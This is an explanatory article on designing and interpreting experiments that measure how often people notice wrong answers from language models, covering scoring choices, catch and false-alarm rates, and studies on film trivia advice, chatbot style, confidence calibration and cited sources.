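# Designing experiments that measure human detection of language model errors

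## What an error-detection experiment consists of

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes answers to whatever people ask it. Many of its answers are right, but the wrong ones often read just as smoothly, so it is hard to know in advance whether a person will notice a mistake. To find out, researchers in psychology, computer science and medicine have run experiments in which they show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, and count how often people notice the errors. The results matter to anyone who uses these systems and to the companies that build them, which train and test their models partly on human judgments about which answers are good.

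Published experiments report very different rates at which people accept an AI's errors. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people make everyday decisions with an assistant, and those who got its recommendation straight away accepted 39% of the faulty ones unchanged. Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, found that people who consulted a chatbot on reasoning puzzles followed its wrong advice about four times in five. The two experiments counted different things, so these figures are not competing measurements of the same human weakness. Following a single trial from start to finish shows how the counts differ.

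### One trial, from question to score

Suppose a model is asked for the total discount when a shop takes 20% off the price of a coat, then another 10% off the reduced price. The model answers 30% and explains that it added the two figures. The correct answer is 28%, since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Before the experiment, the researchers recorded that the model's answer is wrong, and this verdict is the reference label. The evaluator, who may be a lay participant, a paid rater or an expert, reads the answer without seeing the label, then accepts or rejects it. A rejection counts as a caught error and an acceptance as a missed one. If the model had answered 28%, accepting would have been correct and rejecting would have been a false alarm.

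Even in this small example, a trial can count as a catch when the evaluator hasn't usefully detected the error. They might reject the 30% figure because they wrongly believe the true figure is 32%.

Real trials involve more decisions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from human ratings. In one task, evaluators received a passage several thousand words long, a question about it, two candidate answers, and a small model's choice between them with an argument for that choice. They had three minutes, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They rated their confidence that the model was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance. An undecided evaluator who chose 50% was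 therefore recorded as rejecting the answer. Counting 50% as acceptance would have raised the acceptance rate without any change in the evaluators' opinions.

The reference label needs as much scrutiny as the evaluator. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues relied on the judgment of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In a second task, the model wrote computer programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests (34 on average). Medical answers have no comparably clear test. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked four physicians whether each of 150 answers from GPT-3, an early model, was accurate. The physicians could reply yes, maybe or no, and the researchers pooled the replies into "high" and "low" accuracy. One yes and three maybes put an answer in the low group, even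 though no physician had called it inaccurate.

Some of the "low accuracy" labels could also reflect a prejudice against machines. Three of the four physicians also rated answers written by doctors, and, knowing which texts came from the model, they scored the model's accuracy clearly lower than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know which texts came from the model, found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so the gap may have other causes. But if prejudice did lower some ratings, a participant who accepted one of those answers could look fooled without having been wrong.

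How hard a label is to establish depends on where the error came from. A natural error is one that a model makes without being instructed to, so somebody has to find it before it can be labelled. A planted error is one that the experimenters introduce, either by editing an answer or by instructing a model to be wrong, so they know the label from the start. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors because they were comparing six ways of laying out a model's reasoning, and natural errors are hard to control across all six. Some designs fall between the two. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model's errors were natural, but the researchers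 chose the questions because the model was almost certain to get them wrong.

### The two-by-two table

One judgment provides very little information about an evaluator, so an experiment repeats the trial many times and sorts the results by whether the answer was right and whether the evaluator accepted it. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, the base error rate is 20%. Suppose the evaluator rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones.

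| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the evaluator rejects, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. The acceptance rate is 72% over all the answers, but 80% for the right ones and 40% for the wrong ones, so it matters which of these a paper reports. Overall accuracy is the share of judgments that agree with the reference label, here 64 + 12 = 76 out of 100, or 76%.

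An evaluator who accepts every answer without reading it is correct on all 80 right answers and incorrect on all 20 wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 80% and a catch rate of zero. That accuracy is four points higher than the suspicious evaluator's, so anyone who chose between the two on accuracy would hire the one who never finds a mistake.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answers correctly 75% of the time. A participant who always agreed with the model would have scored about 75%, so the researchers tested whether people who talked with the model did better than the model alone.

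A high catch rate can be misleading on its own. If 20% of the answers are wrong, an evaluator who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, a false rejection rate of 100% and an accuracy of 20%. Judging discrimination requires both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Discrimination is how well an evaluator separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of their general tendency to accept answers. AUC and d-prime are two standard ways to express it as a single number.

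Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong answers that people accept, because they count an answer as positive when the evaluator considers it correct. A reader used to medical tests, where a positive result means that something is wrong, would expect the phrase to mean the share of right answers that people reject. Lim and colleagues call that share the false-alarm rate. In the table above, Wen's false positive rate is 40% and Lim's false-alarm rate is 20%.

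### Four tasks that studies call detection

The table fits best when the evaluator judges a displayed answer, as in the coat example. Wen and colleagues ran this task, and their evaluators accepted between 30% and 70% of the wrong answers, depending on the subject matter and how the researchers had trained the model.

Asking people to locate an error is a stricter test than asking whether there is one, because someone who senses that the reasoning is off but picks the wrong step fails. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people a model's reasoning step by step and asked them to pick the step where the error occurred, with "no error" and "I cannot determine" as further options. Across the six layouts, participants picked the correct step in 52% to 96% of the faulty cases and flagged an error in 8% to 21% of the sound ones. Each rate rests on at most 50 judgments, so the differences between layouts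 are rough. Being asked where the error is could also put people on their guard and make them more likely to notice one.

In the advice task, participants answer a question and can use the model's answer, but they are not asked to judge the model. Recchia and colleagues recorded how likely participants thought each possible answer was, before and after they talked with the model. Other researchers look at whether the final answer matches the advice. A match with wrong advice can happen in several ways. The participant may have trusted the model, checked the advice and missed the flaw, or been about to make the same mistake unaided. Some outcomes also don't fit in the two-by-two table. Participants may never open the chatbot, and Shaw and Nave's figure of four in five excludes those cases. Participants may also decline to answer. In the first experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people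 without the model left 36% of the questions unanswered, and people who could consult it left 6%. A participant who reads wrong advice and then writes "I don't know" has not accepted the advice but has not called it wrong either, so it is unclear whether this counts as a catch.

Other studies measure how credible a text seems to participants. In one of the experiments by Shekar and colleagues, participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, the two groups of answers averaged 4.26 and 4.06. The second average doesn't show how many participants would have rejected bad medical advice, because an average of about 4 arises when everybody gives a 4, and also when three quarters of the participants give a 5 and the rest give a 1. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) uses a variant in which people rate the accuracy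 of a statement from 1 to 5 before and after they read a model's response to it. Because they rate the original statement and not the response, even a large shift in the ratings gives no catch rate for the model's own mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues scored the same behaviour in several ways. Each of their 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and getting it installed within a week. For each decision, the assistant gave a three-paragraph recommendation, with one paragraph for each part of the decision. In two of the three decisions, one paragraph broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing an installation two weeks away. Half the participants first answered questions from the assistant about their preferences. The figures below are for the other 90.

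| What counts as missing the planted error | Share of faulty recommendations |
|---|---|
| Accepting the whole recommendation unchanged | 39% |
| Not asking for a change to the faulty paragraph | 57% |
| Not naming the error in a written request | 62% |
| Not reporting afterwards that one had noticed it | 50% |
| Not reporting afterwards that one had noticed it or suspected a problem | 27% |

The same people, looking at the same mistakes, missed between 27% and 62% of them, depending on how misses were counted. The gap between 39% and 57% comes from participants who asked for changes, but not to the faulty paragraph. Participants could ask for any change they preferred, and they accepted only 61% of the entirely sound recommendations, so many rejections had nothing to do with errors. The self-reports are open to hindsight bias, because participants gave them after the researchers had explained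 each mistake. Over both halves of the experiment, participants let the faulty paragraph stand in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the problem.

All five rates are correct, so a pessimist can quote 62% and an optimist 27%. I suspect most readers of either figure would think they knew how often people miss errors.

### The choices on which results turn

Two experiments with the same task can give different results because of other design choices. One choice is which rate to report. An acceptance rate alone combines an evaluator's discrimination with their acceptance threshold, which is how much doubt they need before rejecting an answer. The errors can be natural or planted, and one kind may be easier to spot. If the base error rate is low, evaluators may stop looking for errors. The choice of questions and evaluators determines whether the evaluators know enough to check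 the answers. Pay, feedback and time limits affect whether checking is worth the effort.

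## The view that people accept most wrong answers

People who are guessing usually show it by hesitating, saying "I think", or changing their minds halfway through. A language model can write a guess as smoothly as a fact, so the reader misses the signal that would normally prompt a second look. Researchers who believe that people accept most wrong answers tend to start from this difference. In their account, readers adopt the finished answer instead of forming their own judgment, so they never examine it.

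The review *Why we believe chatbots* traces people's acceptance of wrong answers to ordinary social habits. People treat computers that behave like humans much as they treat humans, and they take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence. They then mistake well-expressed answers for true ones. The review also describes users who trust chatbots too little, so excessive trust is common but not universal.

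Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the form of the information matters. A web search often turns up sources that disagree, which can make people pause, whereas a chatbot gives one decisive answer. The chatbot also answers whether or not it has the information, so someone who lets it answer for them loses the chance to conclude that they don't know. The researchers call the tendency to accept AI output because it is plausible and coherent, without verifying it, "epistemia". Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender" is closely related.

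This view also gives a reason to prefer experiments that don't mention errors to participants. Chatbot users are rarely asked whether an answer was wrong. If people miss errors mainly because they don't start checking, an experiment that tells them to check will overestimate how many errors they catch in everyday use.

### Five experiments with film questions

The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues test this idea most directly, because participants could always say "I don't know". If a fluent answer stops people from asking whether they know enough, they should say so less often, even when the answer is bad.

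The researchers recruited 3,132 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone got the same six questions, including which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* and what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers randomly chose who could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model made by StepFun. Participants did not see the model's name.

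In Study 1a (314 people), participants in the advice group could send each question to the live model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b (310 people) the researchers used stored answers. They took three of the model's answers to each question from Study 1a, and anyone who asked for advice saw one of the three at random. All later studies used the same stored answers.

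Study 2 (812 people) added a financial incentive for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each incorrect one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. All participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Study 3 (843 people) had the same four groups but reminded people of the payment rule at every question. The researchers also dropped the confidence rating because they suspected it had encouraged people to guess. In Study 4 (853 people), the advice appeared automatically beside each question, so nobody could avoid it.

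Two of the researchers sorted the responses by hand. They counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining to answer, and a hesitant "green?" as an answer.

| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", without advice | "I don't know", with advice | Correct, without advice | Correct, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
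| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Secondary reports of this work tend to quote three results together: "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, correct answers fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30 to 76. All three are accurate, but they come from different groups of participants. The fall in "I don't know" responses is from Study 1b and is the largest of the eight comparisons. The fall in correct answers, from 27.5% to 9.2%, pools the participants in Studies 2, 3 and 4 who had no money at stake. The rise in confidence, from 29.6 to 75.9, is from only the Study 2 participants in that pool, and in Study 2 only 17% of responses without advice were "I don't know".

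The confidence result may be the most troubling of the three. Without advice, people in Study 2 were about 30% confident on average and were correct 28% of the time, so the group's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. With advice, people were 76% confident on average and correct 10% of the time. People who declined to answer also rated their confidence, which could have lowered the average for the group without advice, but not by much. Even if all of them had entered zero, the rest of that group would have averaged only about 36%.

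Study 4 shows most clearly where the extra mistakes came from, because everyone in its advice group saw the advice. Among participants with no money at stake, about 27 of every 100 responses without advice were correct, 35 were "I don't know" and 38 were wrong. With advice, about 7 were correct, 1 was "I don't know" and 92 were wrong. Advice added about 53 wrong answers per 100, of which about 33 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" and 20 to the fall in correct answers.

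Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how many answers repeated the advice, so the acceptance rate cannot be read directly from the study. Two of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle is green and that the football team wears white shirts with dark blue trim, match entries on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. A participant who copied every suggestion would therefore have been correct about 11% of the time, or 6% if the researchers marked the white shirts wrong because of the blue trim. The three advice groups with no money at stake scored 10%, 11% and 7%, which is very close to what people would score if they copied nearly everything.

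Putting money at stake helped a little. Participants with money at stake asked for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In all three studies, the advice group got more answers right when money was at stake. But participants with advice still lost between 36 and 39 cents on average over the six questions, while those without it lost between 3 and 7 cents. Saying "I don't know" six times would have cost nothing. The researchers had predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often and that access to advice would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in any of the three studies, and advice lowered the rate of "I don't know" by about as much with money at stake as without it.

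These effects are large and recur across five samples. The fall in correct answers is harder to interpret than the fall in "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from it that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. But someone who had seen none of the films could have got several questions right by guessing, because the accepted answers included "a car" for the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, "a cat" for the pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, and green, brown or blue for the turtle. A participant who would have guessed "a car" but wrote "a Fiat 500" after reading the advice went from right to wrong without giving up any knowledge of the film.

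The count of "I don't know" answers also has a weakness, because it includes blanks and random typing, which can come from boredom as well as doubt. A bored participant who sees a suggestion can copy it instead, so part of the fall in the count could be people who never considered whether they knew the answer. This matters most when participants had nothing at stake, and is a less likely explanation for those who stood to lose money on every wrong answer.

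### Experiments that vary the style

None of the film studies tested whether fluency led people to accept wrong answers. Everyone who received advice saw it in the model's usual confident prose, and no group got the same wrong answers in halting or clumsy prose. Marcoccia and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. People may have trusted the model, or having a ready answer may have made it feel easier to commit to one, or the fluent wording may have suppressed a doubt that would otherwise have made them pause.

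Maggie Liao, of the University of Georgia, and S. Shyam Sundar, of Penn State, came closer to testing the effect of wording by varying how conversational a chatbot was while it gave out false health information. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a prepared set, received incorrect information, and rated the chatbot's credibility. One extreme claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

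In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar report that participants found information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. They explain this by the negative machine heuristic, a readiness to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. A conversational style makes this thought less likely to come to mind, which increases trust. This result supports the fluency account in a way that the film studies cannot, because style was one of the variables the researchers manipulated.

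But the participants were asked to rate credibility, not to find errors. They could also have trusted the chatty version more and still mostly disbelieved it, for example if the average rating rose from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale. And because no group received accurate information, the study cannot show whether people rated the ginger claim lower than they would have rated sound advice. Without that comparison, it cannot show that they failed to tell the difference.

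The same experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check responses. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could click a button to check whether evidence supported the response, a third was required to click it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among participants who clicked to verify. The icon alone did not lower trust, as one would expect if people take in a warning without acting on it.

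When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked, which is more checking than we would expect if scrutiny never started. It is hard to know how much the checking achieved in this group, because those who chose to click may have been the ones who already doubted the claim.

A 2026 Radboud University study, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, addresses a different objection, that people accept wrong answers simply because they know nothing about the subject. Its participants had first passed a quiz on the subject. According to the summary on Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* page, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. Passing a quiz does not guarantee that someone knows the particular fact a chatbot gets wrong, but these participants were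 better placed to notice errors than people with no knowledge of the subject.

People may have marked the eloquent, incorrect chatbot down for its errors even though it was rated the same as the curt, correct one. Suppose the curt chatbot gets an average rating of 5 out of 7, eloquence adds a point, and errors take a point away. The eloquent chatbot then also gets a 5. If people had missed the errors and eloquence still added a point, it would have scored 6. Ratings would also be equal if neither eloquence nor errors affected them, but then the study would not be evidence that fluency raises ratings. Comparing correct and incorrect answers written in the same style would distinguish these explanations.

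### What participants could reasonably assume

In the film studies, participants answered questions and could use the advice as they liked. In the other two projects, they rated a chatbot or what it had told them. Judging whether an answer was right was not the main task in any of the three. People who take the pessimistic view can reply that it isn't people's main task in real life either, and this is a good reply if the claim is about harm. The film studies show that people who can consult a model that is usually wrong end up with more false answers and more confidence in them.

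The claim that people cannot tell when the model is wrong goes further than the claim that they accept most wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues do not report telling participants how often the model failed, or giving them feedback that would have let them work it out. Participants had to rely on what they already believed about AI, and for many questions it is reasonable to believe that a chatbot is mostly right. That belief would have been reasonable even for most of the six questions in this study. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reported that all three failed the one about Monica's vehicle but were often correct on the others. Someone who used one of those models every day had little reason to expect an assistant to be wrong nearly every time.

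In Studies 2 to 4, a correct answer earned 10 cents and an incorrect one cost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct was above 50%. A participant who thought the model was right three times out of four would expect to gain an average of 5 cents by copying it. If they had known it was right about one time in nine, they would have expected to lose nearly 8 cents. In Study 2, participants who had advice and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that rating roughly reflects a probability, answering was sensible for someone who believed the model was right three times out of four, and their mistake was overestimating its accuracy.

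Some of the stored answers contained clues that they were wrong. In one, Monica was "played by Monica Bellucci" and drove an Alfa Romeo, but Paola Cortellesi plays her in the film. In another, Agatha from *The Grand Budapest Hotel* had a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck, but the mark is on her face and is shaped like Mexico. Only someone who remembered the film could have used these clues. Reading the answer more carefully would not have helped anyone else, because a boar on the bow of a pirate ship is as believable to them as a bird.

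Participants also received almost no correct advice, so nearly all the trials fall in the two-by-two table's row for wrong answers. The studies therefore can't measure discrimination, meaning whether participants would have trusted good advice more than bad.

Among other responses to this criticism, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the model usually fails, so that nobody could explain the loss of "I don't know" answers as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This partly answers the criticism by showing that relying on the model did not help participants. But whether relying on it was sensible depends on what participants had reason to believe, and they did not know how the researchers had picked the questions.

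Marcoccia and colleagues also point to earlier research on advice. People usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it when moving halfway would serve them better. Advice that conflicts with their own view also usually lowers their confidence. The film participants did the opposite on both counts, which the researchers take as a sign that the fluent answer ended deliberation too early. The argument is serious, but it assumes that participants already had a view of their own. The researchers did not ask for an answer before showing the advice, so they can't separate people who dropped a belief from people who never had one. Moving halfway also makes most sense when both people know about the same amount. A participant who doesn't remember the film and believes the source is well informed has good reason to move further.

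The researchers' best evidence against a purely rational explanation is the effect of money. If participants had been confident that the model was mostly right, a small reward for accuracy should have changed little. In Study 4, with advice on the screen, the reward raised correct answers from 7% to 14% and "I don't know" from 1% to 7%. Some people evidently had doubts or knowledge that they did not use without a reward. The researchers did not record whether anyone consulted other sources, so participants might instead have looked the answers up. But then participants without advice would probably have improved too, and in Studies 3 and 4 they did not.

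Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of money that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". This claim is narrower than saying that people cannot recognise a wrong answer, and it allows that people might do considerably better when they have a reason to check. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct.

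## The view that people can tell right answers from wrong ones, imperfectly

The film studies could not show whether people trust good advice more than bad, because nearly all the advice was bad. Researchers with a more hopeful view show people a mix of right and wrong answers and ask how confident they are in each. If people are more confident in the right answers on average, their judgments contain some information about correctness, even if they accept almost everything. The high acceptance rate may then only mean that people don't reject an answer until they doubt it strongly, and a better presentation might help them act on doubts they already have.

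### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence read from the model itself. In the announcement of the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version (UC Irvine, 2025), Mark Steyvers described a calibration gap and a discrimination gap between people and models.

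Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Someone who gives 80% confidence to a set of answers is well calibrated if 80% of them are right. The researchers grouped judgments with similar confidence into bands and calculated the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight given to bands with more judgments, and zero is perfect. They measured discrimination with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who gives 60% confidence to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time has no calibration error but an AUC of only 0.5, which is chance.

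GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of the four options. For the trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". They chose 350 exam questions for each model and 336 trivia questions, spread roughly evenly from low to high model confidence.

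In the first experiment, 122 people recruited through Prolific each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and its usual explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's confidence, and received a fixed fee of $5 or $8. The table also includes a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o, trivia |
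|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people, matched explanations | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people, matched explanations | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People shown the usual explanations would be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about six times in ten. That is only slightly better than guessing, but people did better than guessing with all three models and both types of question, and most of them had no specialist knowledge.

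Participants' behavior on the exam questions also supports this view. After judging each of the model's answers, they chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model had been right only 39% of the time, compared with about 50% across all the questions. If a different choice counts as a rejection, the catch rate was about 22% and the false rejection rate about 14%. So people disagreed with the model more often when it was wrong, but this didn't make their answers more accurate, because the ones they chose instead were right only 33% of the time.

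The calibration gap is harder to interpret than the discrimination gap because of how the researchers chose the questions. GPT-4o answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 that participants saw. Anyone who knew from experience that the model gets most trivia right would therefore have looked overconfident. This selection affects the model's own calibration much less, because that is calculated by comparing confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. But selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which answered 51% of all the exam questions correctly and 50% of the chosen ones. People's calibration error was larger for PaLM 2 than for either of the other models.

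### Explanations that match the model's confidence

If the model's own confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than people do, an obvious remedy is to tell people how confident the model is. In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that expressed the model's confidence in its answer as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Each explanation was long, short or without reasons.

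People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and how sure the model was, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The wording that participants saw was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so an answer could be worded as "sure" when the model had assigned it a probability of 30%. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched those from 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched those above 75%. In the remaining judgments, the gap in AUC between people and model was smaller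 by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and half for GPT-4o. The calibration gap shrank by about 70% for GPT-3.5 and by half for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o, people's calibration error fell below the model's.

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, which is still better than the 0.589 with the usual explanations. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure, and the AUCs were 0.678 and 0.689. On the other hand, the wording was uninformative most of the time, so participants had no reason to learn that it could be informative. People who used a model whose hedges were always accurate might come to rely on them more.

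The improvement is good evidence that people can understand and use a hedge, but weaker evidence that they can detect errors, because the additional information came from the model. When a model is confident but wrong, wording that matches its confidence makes the error harder to catch. Matching also did not improve the participants' own answers to the exam questions.

All three models are now old, and the benefit of matched wording depends on how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared GPT-4o with its much later successor GPT-5.6 Sol at matching texts to their authors. GPT-4o's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 60 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by one point. But DeepSeek V4, another recent model, had high confidence and low accuracy, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found that newer models are not always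 better calibrated. Researchers therefore can't apply the numbers in the table to current systems, but they can reuse the method.

### Sources and contradictions

Besides a model's hedges, an answer can contain clues that people can check for themselves, such as a link to a source or an explanation that contradicts itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a small exploratory study of which clues people use. Sixteen people answered three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong.

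The numbers are small, but the recordings show how people caught errors. One participant stopped trusting ChatGPT after noticing inconsistencies in its answers to simple questions. Another accepted an answer about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong. In a second round, participants returned to the same questions with suggestions for follow-up prompts. Over both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

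Kim and colleagues then tested these clues in a preregistered experiment. The 308 participants each answered eight questions that had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from "Theta", a fictional AI system, and knew it could be wrong but not that it was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers prepared a right and a wrong answer to every question, and planted the errors by asking ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct.

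| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

An explanation on its own raised people's acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by nearly 5. Without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, sources must have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more trusting or more suspicious in general. When an explanation was already present, adding sources had a smaller effect, raising acceptance of right answers by less than 2 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones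 by about 6.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People who were already doubtful may have been more likely to click, so clicking may explain only part of the difference. Although the sources were unusually good (real, relevant and mostly accurate), participants who clicked still went along with Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time.

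Contradictions had a similar effect. In three of the 12 wrong explanations, the details did not fit the answer. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave its population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The gap of nearly 14 points is statistically significant, but the researchers did not vary the contradictions on purpose. The contradictions happened to occur in the answers to three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable anyway. The result also gives pessimists some support, since participants accepted most of the wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted them.

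### What a weak signal is worth

An AUC of 0.59 is better than chance, but it may not be good enough to act on. Suppose 25 of 100 answers are wrong, and an evaluator is willing to reject one in five right answers. If their confidence in right and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.59 means they reject about 30% of the wrong answers. They therefore reject seven or eight wrong answers along with 15 right ones, and the error rate among the answers they keep falls only from 25% to about 23%. With an AUC of 0.69, about the best that matched explanations achieved, they reject 11 wrong answers while still rejecting 15 right ones, and the error rate falls to about 19%.

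A user who needs reliable answers has to give up many more of the right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that withholds the answers in which it has least confidence. With an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant also withholding 52% of the right answers. The loss was still about 28% at 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The exact loss depends on how confidence is distributed, but a person who filters answers by their own confidence faces the same trade-off. None of the people in the Irvine experiments came close to 0.85 on average.

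Supporters of the hopeful view can reply that judgments too unreliable for accepting or rejecting answers outright can still help people decide which answers to check. In the example with an AUC of 0.59, an evaluator who looked up the 22 or 23 answers they trusted least would find seven or eight errors, compared with five or six in a random batch of the same size. Doubt can also prompt further questions, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with an unreliable model outscored both the model and people working alone.

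### Judging the question or judging the answer

More seriously, people can achieve an AUC above 0.5 without being able to recognise a wrong answer. Questions that look hard to people are often hard for models too. Someone who trusts a model less on hard-looking questions will, on average, be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, even without reading them.

The effect needn't be strong to reproduce the Irvine result. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions look easy and 50 look hard, and that the model answers 35 of the easy-looking ones and 25 of the hard-looking ones correctly. An evaluator ignores the answers and is more confident whenever the question looks easy. If we draw one of the 60 right answers and one of the 40 wrong ones at random, the probability that the right answer is to an easy-looking question and the wrong one to a hard-looking question is 35/60 × 25/40,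 or 0.36. The probability that both questions look equally hard is 0.48, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, about the same as for people who read the answers and explanations in the first Irvine experiment.

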